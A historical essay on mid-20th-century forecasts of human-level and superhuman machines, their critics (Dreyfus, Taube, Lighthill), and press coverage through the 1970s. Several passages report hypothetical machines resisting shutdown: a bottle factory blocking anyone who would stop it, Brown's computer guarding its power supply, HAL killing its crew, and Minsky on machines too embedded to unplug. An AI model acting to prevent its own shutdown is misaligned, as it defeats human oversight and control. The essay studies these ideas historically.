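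Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. He thought that believing anything else meant believing in magic or denying that people have wills of their own.

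Samuel's argument is a good answer to someone who fears that a computer will wake up and rebel, but it doesn't address Wiener's bottle factory, which also has no will. The factory ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do, because he told it the wrong thing. Samuel's subsidiary intentions make the problem worse. A machine whose goal is to produce as many bottles as possible could keep its power supply on and prevent anyone from stopping the line, since both are means to that goal, even if nobody had written these intentions down.

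Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession", and said that blaming computers for human failings was a disservice to civilisation. He thought the benefits computers had brought since then showed the fears to be largely unjustified. But Wiener's warning was about machines too fast and capable for people to supervise, and the computers of 1981 were mostly doing accounts and storing records. Samuel also remarked that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen how powerful computers would become.

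Wiener kept returning to Samuel's checkers program. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in August 1963, he asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. Samuel had built the program and chosen every feature it evaluated, and he still lost to it.

### Whether a teacher has to understand more than the machine

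Samuel also told Burck that people would always stay ahead of machines, because it takes a greater degree of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", to teach a machine to be intelligent than to do the intelligent thing oneself. Still, he thought that in about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He also expected programs that would let a machine design and build a more powerful one, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but only after people had worked out how to do it and shown the machines.

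Samuel's own program is evidence against the strong form of this claim. He had to understand how to make a program learn, but not to understand checkers as well as the program eventually did. The claim about understanding is more plausible, because in 1964 nearly every working program depended on someone who had analysed the task in detail. But evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so understanding cannot be necessary in every case. Good had already observed in 1959 that people might copy the brain's structure without knowing how it worked.

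Samuel recognised one exception, which was that someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might then act independently of people. He thought this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because scientists knew far too little about how the brain is connected.

Burck supported Samuel's view with an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The arithmetic is wrong, and the total is at least about a million times too high. At those prices, ten billion cells would cost $500 million. Burck's average of 100 connections per cell would add $10 billion, and his highest figure of 10,000 would add $1 trillion. The lower total, $10.5 billion, is roughly twice the top of the range Good had given in 1962.

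### Taube on Gödel and translation

In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube published *Computers and Common Sense*, one of the first books against artificial intelligence. His first major argument relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. In any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about numbers have no proof. A computer follows formal rules, so Taube concluded that it could not be intelligent.

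Muehlhauser points out that Taube never seems to have addressed the obvious reply that the human brain is intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine might be too. Besides, the theorem is about what a system can prove, and much intelligent work involves no proof. A program that uses rules of thumb to guess the best move in checkers, and is sometimes wrong, is no more limited by the theorem than a person who does the same.

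Taube's argument about translation was better. The words of two languages do not match one to one. English has one verb for knowing a fact and knowing a person, and French has two. Taube thought that choosing the right word takes intuition and that computers have none. Shannon was much more sympathetic to the research, but he wrote in 1963 that machine translation was mediocre and that first-rate translation would need a program with at least some primitive notion of meaning. In 1966 an official American committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work.

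Taube was therefore right about the translation programs of his day. Apart from Gödel's theorem, he gave almost no reason to think a computer could never have anything like intuition. Modern language models translate well, and they learned to do it from examples instead of from a list of matching words. Taube also seems to have argued that machines could not learn at all, though he admitted that some already learned to play checkers.

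### Neisser on motive and emotion

The psychologist Ulric Neisser had worked with Selfridge on pattern recognition. They had observed that people often do not know how they recognise something, which makes it hard to write a program to recognise it. In a 1963 article in *Science*, Neisser argued that human thought also differs from a program's in that it develops over a lifetime, never entirely loses its connection with feelings, and nearly always serves several motives at once. A chess program is designed only to win, whereas a woman playing chess with her father may also want to spare his feelings and be home by six.

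Simon answered this objection in a 1967 paper. He agreed that a theory of thinking had to account for emotion and mixed motives, and suggested that a program could do so if urgent events could interrupt whatever it was working on. A person who hears a scream stops doing sums, and Simon thought part of the function of emotion was to cause such interruptions.

Neisser's description of people was convincing, and it weakened Simon and Newell's claim that their programs explained human thought, but it weakened the forecasts much less. Samuel's program beat him at checkers without having motives, and a machine would not need emotions to design better machines. Motives matter more for work such as running a school, where much of the difficulty is balancing what different people want.

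### How supporters explained the hostility

Supporters of the research thought much of the opposition had little to do with evidence. Paul Armer of RAND wrote *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* in September 1960 because he believed negative attitudes were holding the research back. He tried to refute some of the usual arguments, but he mainly asked doubters to tolerate the work, even if they remained unconvinced.

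One problem was that people kept changing the definition of thinking. Campaigne quoted an engineer named Meszar, who had written in 1953 that if an automatic system can adequately reproduce a mental process, the process is not thinking. By that definition, no machine can ever think. Campaigne listed what programs had done since then, including freshman calculus and the design of motors. He had asked his colleagues what would convince them and despaired of getting them to agree. Some would accept a machine that outperformed even one person, while others would insist that it outperform everyone.

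Wiener attributed part of the resistance to taboo. He wrote that even scientists thought it improper to mention living beings and machines "in the same breath", much as earlier generations had resented the idea that people descended from animals.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that the objections were wrong. People can have bad motives for a correct opinion, and the researchers had motives too, since their careers depended on the promise of the field.

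### Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence"

The most substantial critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. RAND published his report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965, and he expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Dreyfus observed that research on game playing, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly at first and then met unexpected difficulties. He compared the researchers to alchemists who had produced many beautifully coloured solutions but no gold. He argued that the researchers treated intelligence as a continuum, on which any advance brought them closer to the goal, and he likened this to climbing a tree to reach the Moon.

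Hubert Dreyfus argued that there were four kinds of intelligent activity and that digital computers could handle only two of them. He included checkers in what computers could handle, but not chess. He thought that something at the edge of a good chess player's attention makes one part of the board look promising, and that only then does the player count out moves, rather than examining them one after another from the start.

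Dreyfus also argued that real situations contain so many possibly relevant facts that a program trying to consider them all would never finish, while a program that ignored some would sometimes miss one that mattered. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its past results, but a particular race may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner.

### Papert's rebuttal

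Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry answer to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that there is some limit in principle to what computers can do, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs had already achieved.

Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer could not, even in principle, produce intelligent behaviour, since it has a finite number of states while people can respond to an indefinite number of situations. He did not deny that some other kind of machine could be intelligent, because he accepted that the brain is a device that processes information. Papert answered that Dreyfus's argument compares the computer with an imaginary person, since real people at the races also overlook the goldenrod. If a program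 has to be infallible to count as intelligent, he argued, no human being is intelligent either. He added that a limit would mean little unless Dreyfus could say where it was.

Muehlhauser found that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, in which people wrote explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus's claim holds up well if it is limited to those methods, and Muehlhauser judges the 1965 critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The claim was wrong about digital computers in general, since the language models that now hold conversations and prove theorems run on digital computers.

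Dreyfus's claim of stagnation was about the programs of the day, and he was careless with the facts about them. He had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and had twice told how a ten-year-old beat one. While a later article by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making predictions. Papert replied that most of the research Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early papers, and that those programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of errors.

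Dreyfus also explained the difference between chess and checkers partly by wrongly claiming that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With an average of seven legal moves in each position, there are 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, lines of play of that length. Examining them at a million per second would take about 2,500 years. Dreyfus may have been thinking of the limit in Samuel's program, which could follow a few lines that far when captures forced the moves.

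Dreyfus also cited a robot arm at MIT that took minutes to pick up a block, and he doubted that such a machine could ever play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to reprogram, and that the same robot had already caught a ball. The delay came from the equipment, so it was not evidence of a limit on what such machines could do.

Dreyfus also made a comparison with spaceflight. He wrote that ten years earlier, a flight to the Moon had been science fiction and a machine that could read print had been expected soon, but now the Moon project was well under way and there was still no versatile print reader. Papert replied that the Moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that a print reader had to be cheaper than a typist, while nobody expected a Moon rocket to compete on price. By then, several dozen kinds of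 print reader were on sale.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Fairthorne had given Good much the same warning about small neural networks.

Dreyfus had a stronger case when he claimed that the existing methods would soon run into trouble. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion had passed two months before Papert finished his memo, and Greenblatt's program was a respectable tournament player but nowhere near a champion. On timing, Papert was closer to Dreyfus than his tone suggests. He conceded that even a machine that only played chess or used carpenter's tools might need much more knowledge than any program had ever had, perhaps more than one programmer could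 supply. He thought the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people, and he gave no date for overcoming them.

Papert also scorned the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. He thought intelligence would come from a large store of knowledge and definite operations on it. Dreyfus thought that progress on the hardest tasks would require a new kind of computer, modelled on the brain. Neither expected people to achieve intelligence by simulating enormous networks of artificial neurons on digital computers and letting the networks learn.

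## How magazines and popular writers presented the forecasts, 1958 to 1970

Dreyfus's RAND report and Papert's memo probably had few readers outside the field. Most other people who heard of the forecasts probably did so through magazines, television and, in 1968, a film.

### *Time* on the Teddington conference

Time covered a conference on "The Mechanization of Thought Processes" at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. The online copy of the article is undated, but the reporter wrote that the conference took place "last week". History of Information's *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence* dates the conference to 24 to 27 November 1958, so the article must have come out around the start of December, a year after Simon's talk in Pittsburgh.

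*Time*'s reporter called existing computers "mental defectives" at everything except mathematics and logic, but treated the speakers' hopes for later ones with respect. S. Gill of Ferranti, a British computer manufacturer, expected machines that could learn to compose music, direct air traffic and perform surgery. A machine would start as an apprentice, watching human surgeons until it reached their level, then take over from them and keep improving, "far surpassing humans". *Time* printed this forecast of superhuman machines, at least in one occupation at a time, without a date or any sign of alarm.

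Two of the speakers expected machines to do most of the work in their own professions but not the most senior jobs. J. H. H. Merriman, a deputy director at the British Treasury, thought machines would replace clerks and middle-rank executives, but government would always need high executives "such as deputy directors". Lucien Mehl of the French National School of Administration thought machines could find the relevant laws and precedents and even decide cases, as long as a human judge reviewed the decisions.

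The *Time* reporter described Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem as perhaps the least optimistic speaker. Bar-Hillel doubted that machines would ever be bright enough to search a mass of literature and extract what mattered, though he explained that by "ever" he meant the next two or three decades. He accepted the conference's slogan that an appropriate machine could do whatever a person can do. A reader of *Time* would have concluded that experts thought such machines were possible and disagreed only about when they would arrive.

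### *Fortune*'s three fears

Burck's article in *Fortune* of October 1964 was much longer, and its readers were mainly business people. He began with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, then listed three fears about computers. Computers might put so many people out of work that free enterprise could not cope. They might become so intelligent that they left most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". Or they might make decisions so neatly that people stopped making the important ones themselves, including the moral ones.

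Burck dismissed the fear about jobs in a few lines because an earlier article in the series had dealt with it. To judge the other two fears, he arranged the researchers by how much they expected of computers. The "conservative extremists" thought no machine could ever form concepts and generalise as people do. Burck placed Samuel near the centre, and discussed Newell, Simon and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists".

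These three did expect more than most of their colleagues, so the label was accurate in that sense. But readers couldn't learn from it who had the better evidence, and few executives would have wanted to plan around an extremist's views. The label also made the moderates look more cautious than they were. Samuel, for example, expected businessmen to be discussing their problems with computers by about 1984.

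Much of Burck's own case against the optimists was about art. In 1957 Simon had cited the computer music from the University of Illinois as a promising sign. Burck wrote that repeated hearings of it "tend to induce exasperation". He also printed a poem by Auto-beatnik, a program that picked words at random to fit fixed sentence patterns and had produced the line "these obscure toilets shall squat". To make a computer write like Shakespeare, he argued, someone would first have to work out exactly what makes Shakespeare good and write it down as rules. The rules would probably be several times as long as the plays and poems.

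Burck included Newell and Simon's answer. They imagined a very large program, written by many people over a long time, that had access to a rich environment and could change itself based on experience. At some point it might surprise even its makers, and people would then have to call it creative or change their definition of creativity. Their argument was better than Burck's, which assumed that all of a program's skill has to come from its programmer. Samuel's checkers program was already a counterexample to that assumption.

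The fear about decisions came from an article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They warned that people would treat hard choices as routine calculations. For example, a computer might plan a highway's route from physical measurements alone and ignore how ugly the result would be. They also worried that military computers would react too fast for the officers supposed to be in charge.

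Burck called this a one-sided case built on supposition, though he thought only fools would ignore it. His main reply was that a company leaving its judgment to a machine would lose business to smarter competitors. That argument would fail if a machine's decisions became better than an executive's, or nearly as good and far cheaper, because competition would then push companies to let machines make more of them.

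Burck ended the article cheerfully, writing that people had "a stupendous thing" working for them and that trying to imitate human behaviour would teach them a great deal about themselves. Earlier he had admitted that if computers ever exceeded human brainpower, broadly defined, people would finally be outwitted. He thought this unlikely, mostly because of Samuel's claim that a teacher has to understand more than the machine. The ending is about the misuse of ordinary computers, and he never considered what would happen if Newell and Simon were right.

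### Arthur C. Clarke on television and in *Playboy*

Arthur C. Clarke accepted the forecasts and welcomed them. In 1964, on the BBC science programme *Horizon*, he said that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world would be machines. He called the computers of the day morons, but predicted that they would start to think within another generation and eventually outthink their makers completely. He compared this to modern humans replacing the Neanderthals, and thought people should feel privileged to be a stepping stone to something higher.

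Another generation from 1964 would be about 1990, close to the date Minsky gave Burck, also in 1964. But Clarke was predicting when machines would begin to think, and he gave no date for when they would overtake people.

Clarke made the case at length in Playboy in December 1968. Oliver Selfridge of MIT had remarked that hardly anyone believed computers were already thinking, "except for a rabid fringe". Clarke agreed that few people believed this, but wrote that the fringe would be right in the long run. A program called Doctor had conducted psychiatric interviews so well that 60% of the patients refused to believe they had been talking to a machine. Clarke thought this showed only that most conversation requires little intelligence.

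He expected that once machines could think, they would improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". After a very few generations of computers, each lasting perhaps a few months, there would be "a mental explosion" and ultraintelligent machines would replace the merely intelligent ones. Five generations of four months each, for example, would take 20 months.

This is Good's argument, and Clarke quoted both Good and Minsky's 1966 passage. He gave Good's line about the last invention but left out its condition that the machine be docile. Good had compared building such a machine to playing with fire, which had once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke warned in reply that this time people might be the "other animals".

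The essay gives vaguer dates than the broadcast. Clarke placed ultraintelligent machines "just below our horizon", and expected that long before the late 21st century even superior people would be unable to sell their talents. He imagined that the world would later have perhaps a million people, many of them nomads, and would have largely returned to wilderness. The machines would have their own civilisation in the deep sea or in orbit.

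Clarke saw no reason why people and machines could not live side by side for centuries, and he cited the Amish, who prosper in Pennsylvania while rejecting much of modern technology. But the Amish can do this because the stronger society around them tolerates them, and Clarke gave no reason to expect the machines to be tolerant. He seems to have had some doubts himself. Near the end he retold Fredric Brown's short story about a supercomputer that is asked whether there is a God and answers "Now there is" after making sure that nobody can cut off its power.

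### *2001: A Space Odyssey*

Far more people probably encountered an intelligent machine in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film that Clarke wrote with its director, Stanley Kubrick. The spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, talks, plays chess, reads lips and kills most of the crew. The H in its name stands for "heuristically programmed", after the method of Newell and Simon. HAL first operates in 1992 in the film and in 1997 in Clarke's novel. Perhaps by coincidence, these years match the two ends of the range implied by Minsky's 1967 forecast.

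HAL is much closer to a human-level machine than to an ultraintelligent one. It doesn't design a successor, and the last surviving astronaut manages to disconnect it.

Good's contribution is hard to trace. In 1966 Kubrick had 21 scientists interviewed for a prologue to *2001*, mainly to persuade audiences that life on other worlds was a serious subject. Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, reports that Good was one of them and suggested telepathy as a possible next stage of human evolution. Some of the 21 also talked about "ultra-intelligent" computers with personalities. Kubrick dropped the prologue because the film was too long. When the transcripts were published in 2005, Good stood by what he had said and added that his Windows 98 computer told lies and would count as neurotic if it were human.

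Good also advised Kubrick in some way. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise him, while the university's library blog says only that he was a consultant before he moved to the United States that year. Hollywood may be a mistake, since Kubrick's set was at Borehamwood, near London, and Good was then living in England. The library blog supposes HAL owed much to Good but names no feature of HAL that came from him.

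Minsky gave a fuller account in a 2011 interview, published as Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first visited him to find out whether computer graphics were good enough for the film. He decided they were not, so artists drew HAL's screens by hand. He then invited Minsky to the studio for about three days. Kubrick would not tell him the plot, and Minsky knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. Minsky's most visible contribution was a sketch, on the back of an envelope, of the mechanical hands on the ship's small pods. According to Stork, a wrench fell from the top of the huge rotating set during the visit and nearly killed Minsky.

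Kubrick also asked Minsky whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembered answering that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. This answer is far more cautious than the forecast in his 1967 book. He may have been more careful with Kubrick than with his readers, or he may have remembered his answer, 45 years later, as better than it was.

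### *Life* and the "first electronic person"

The most alarming article came out in *Life* on 20 November 1970. The contents page advertised the "fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own" (Life, 1970). The machine was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California, whose name the magazine spelled "Shaky" throughout.

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described watching a scientist type an order for a robot to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into each room until it found the platform, pushed a ramp against it, drove up the ramp and nudged the block off. Darrach wrote that this would challenge a lively four-year-old. He added that, with the right equipment, the robot could explore the Moon for months without any instructions from Earth.

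He then quoted Minsky as saying "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years (1973 to 1978) there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

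Darrach wrote that he checked this with other researchers. Many thought the timetable was "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come and that it might end war and poverty. He mentioned that many computer scientists regarded talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla", but said most of these sceptics were engineers preoccupied with hardware.

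The article says more about losing control of the machines than *Time*, *Fortune* or *Playboy* had. Minsky and his colleagues at MIT expected an intelligence explosion, and Minsky feared that "the spiral could get out of control". Darrach asked why people could not just unplug the machines. Minsky replied that switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave America at the mercy of the Russians. If machines took control, he said, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and with luck might become their pets.

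### The errors and Minsky's denial

Much of what Darrach wrote is unreliable. Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser collected Raphael's account and several others from histories of the field. He also found other errors in the article, such as "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing.

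Other evidence supports Raphael. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, who also worked on the robot, recalls that the team moved to a new computer in 1970 and began rewriting most of the software around then. The task itself was real, and the web history *1967* has photographs of Shakey with the block and the ramp dated 7 October 1969, more than a year before the article. Darrach may have seen a film of the task or heard someone describe it, then written about it as if he had watched it in person.

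Darrach certainly exaggerated what the robot could do. Shakey moved slowly and laboriously around half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who knew the project, guesses that it travelled less than a kilometre in its whole working life. Darrach gave its speed as four miles an hour, which would have taken it a kilometre in less than ten minutes.

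Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". He said that at the time he had actually agreed with John McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, so Minsky may have been projecting a later opinion back to 1970.

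The idea of a machine that quickly educates itself sounds like Minsky, who had predicted "a rapid evolutionary process" under his own name in 1966. He also liked to provoke people. At Teddington he had suggested that the first intelligent machines might refuse to admit they were machines, and *Time*'s reporter thought he was "perhaps joking only slightly." He could have made a similar remark that Darrach reported as a serious prediction.

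The date is the least believable part. Minsky's forecasts of 1964 and 1967 pointed to the 1990s, and nothing had happened by 1970 that would explain making the date about twenty years earlier. Minsky promptly denied the quotation, and a colleague says that Darrach invented others, so "three to eight years" should not count as one of Minsky's forecasts. The "15 years" deserves little more trust, because Darrach didn't name anyone who had predicted it.

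The quotations changed further as people repeated them. *American Heritage* (2001) quoted Minsky as saying in 1967 that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". In *Life*, he gave no date and described being kept as pets as the lucky outcome.

### Ridicule, alarm and unemployment

These writers made fun of the computers, which *Time* called half-witted and Clarke called "mechanical morons", but none of them ridiculed the forecasters. *Time* reported the forecasts calmly, and Burck admired the researchers' ingenuity while reassuring his readers. Clarke looked forward to the predicted machines, while Darrach was frightened of them.

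These few articles are by people who chose to write about the subject, so it is harder to tell how many editors ignored it. The press also covered intelligent machines in other ways, though stories about a robot or a clever program did not necessarily mention that machines might one day surpass people. In October 1967, *Life* ran a long feature on whether a computer could learn to "think", which Graham-Cumming (2026) reproduces in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* mentions a *New York Times* article of April 1968 on Shakey and two other robot projects.

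Unemployment seems to have received more attention than the prospect of machines smarter than people. Burck wrote in 1964 that it was the fear that worried "the columnists and commentators", and Clarke complained in 1968 that very few studies of the social effects of computers had considered intellectually superior machines. He thought people were too busy with the present and falsely reassured by the stupidity of existing computers, and he compared them to a maker of buggy whips in 1900 who felt safer every time he passed a broken-down car.

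Clarke still spent much of his essay on work. He quoted Burck's prediction that the computer would "doubtless" be remembered for keeping the American economy growing, not for causing mass unemployment. Clarke thought this might hold for some decades, but that historians of the late 21st century, "human and otherwise", would find the "doubtless" funny. By then, he wrote, society would have to plan for "full unemployment". He expected the last human jobs to include gardening, fishing and construction, with trained apes taking over some of the work. These jobs resemble the work in rough surroundings that Simon had predicted in 1960 people would keep.

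These articles discussed superhuman machines despite the concern about jobs, but that concern shaped what Clarke wrote about them. He treated boredom as the greatest enemy people would face once machines did all the work, and wrote much less about whether people could control the machines. *Life* covered the question of control in more depth, alongside an invented account of a robot hurrying down a corridor.

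## What became of the forecasts, 1970 to 2026

*Life* printed its story about Shakey near the end of the field's most hopeful period, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973. By the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard a human-level machine would be to build, and for many years afterwards few experts discussed one as a medium-term possibility.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund artificial intelligence, so it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he wrote that people had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972".

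Lighthill put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion: the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. A program that may use any selection from 10 facts has 1,024 selections to consider. With 20 facts it has about a million, and with 30 about a billion, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts. Programs did well only when their makers gave them a great deal of knowledge about one kind of problem. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. This counted against the hope, which Newell and Simon had held, that a few general principles would carry over from one task to the next.

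Some scientists were still making bold forecasts. Lighthill had letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them. The people he thanked for their help included I. J. Good, who in 1965 had predicted such machines by the end of the century, but also Minsky, McCarthy and about fifty others.

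Lighthill judged past results better than he predicted future ones. He thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. Computers later became able to do both. But his report destroyed much of the British academic world's confidence in the field for almost a decade, and the government later ended its support for the research at all but two universities.

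### McCarthy stops giving dates

John McCarthy answered Lighthill in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the purpose of rules of thumb was to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving for its own sake, whether by people or machines.

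But McCarthy accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that people occasionally invented general schemes that were supposed to handle any problem once they had the right knowledge. Belief in such schemes, including Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, had led to published predictions with dates, and "regrettably they were mistaken". He asked future inventors to express their hopes more cautiously. He had been too hopeful himself. He had bet £250 that chess programs would improve much faster than they did, and he lost when the bet ended in 1978.

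By 1972 McCarthy had said that a machine with all of a person's intellectual abilities might take five years or five hundred. Muehlhauser could trace this range back only to 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The 1972 statement makes it a little easier to believe Minsky's recollection that he and McCarthy agreed on a similar range around 1970.

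In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy was still sure that people would eventually build machines capable of any intellectual task humans can do, and he wrote that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. But nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project likely to produce it by a given date. He compared the state of the theory to genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA. A range of five to 500 years fairly described what researchers knew, though it was of little use for planning a budget.

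### The survey of 1972

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known survey on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) reported the 1972 answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later.

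The 20-year forecasts ran out in 1992 and the 50-year forecasts in 2022, and nobody had built such a machine by either date. Only the respondents who chose more than 50 years can still be right.

The exact percentages are slightly uncertain. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25% for periods of 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. These add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people. In that case, 29% expected a human-level machine within 20 years (only one person expected it within ten), 31% in 20 to 50 years and 40% later, which is nearly the same result. Michie's paper gives little detail about how the poll was done and leaves it unclear whether he ran it himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

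Katja Grace observed in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years, while the median in most later surveys was 30 to 40 years. The respondents had few options, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, computer scientists in 1972 do not seem to have been more optimistic than their successors. The survey doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1960, before the disappointments.

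Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop, so he could only collect opinions. He also explained why researchers had misjudged the difficulty. Software had guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back using fairly simple equations, because little in space is unexpected. Going to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at such tasks after a lifetime of practice, and wrongly concludes that they are simple.

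Language was difficult for a similar reason. Michie borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse to give some women a demonstration permit. "They" means the councilmen if the reason is that "they feared violence", but the women if the reason is that "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same either way, so a program needs some information about politics to identify who is meant.

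The survey also included a question about whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". In June of the same year, McCarthy, Michie and eight others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their research. Powell (2023) finds that they predicted risks but put off acting on them until the technology was more advanced, and argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate.

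### The quiet years

Interest in artificial intelligence revived in the early 1980s, when companies began to use expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser concludes that this interest was mostly in useful products rather than human-level machines. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three were made by extending the trend in computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

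Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, made a similar argument in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for *Time* in the late 1970s. He observed that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, and predicted that computers would begin to match the brain's reasoning power in the 1990s. Computers kept getting faster, but nobody yet knew how to use that speed to make them intelligent.

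Expectations had become very low by 2006, when researchers gathered at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop there. The organisers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Only nine people expected it within 25 years.

### What collections of old forecasts can show

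Several researchers have tried to measure how well people predict human-level machines. Two contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned about the dangers of such machines, found 257 predictions about artificial intelligence made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed these in 2012. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarised the results and added case studies.

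The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or when. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come.

Armstrong and colleagues thought this was to be expected. Experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts the first human-level machine gets no such practice. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished work that mainly requires effort, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that requires a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They questioned whether anyone could predict when that proof would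 come, and suggested that the arrival of a human-level machine might be just as hard to predict.

Case studies of the early predictions show that credentials were a poor guide to accuracy. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop knew as much about computers as anyone, and their proposal was careful and well organised, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. Expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted the next few years much better.

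Hopeful researchers are more willing to publish forecasts, which can badly distort a collection like this one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 researchers expect a human-level machine within 20 years and the other 90 expect a longer wait. If five of the 10 publish a forecast but only three of the 90 do, a historian who counted the forecasts would wrongly conclude that most of the field was hopeful.

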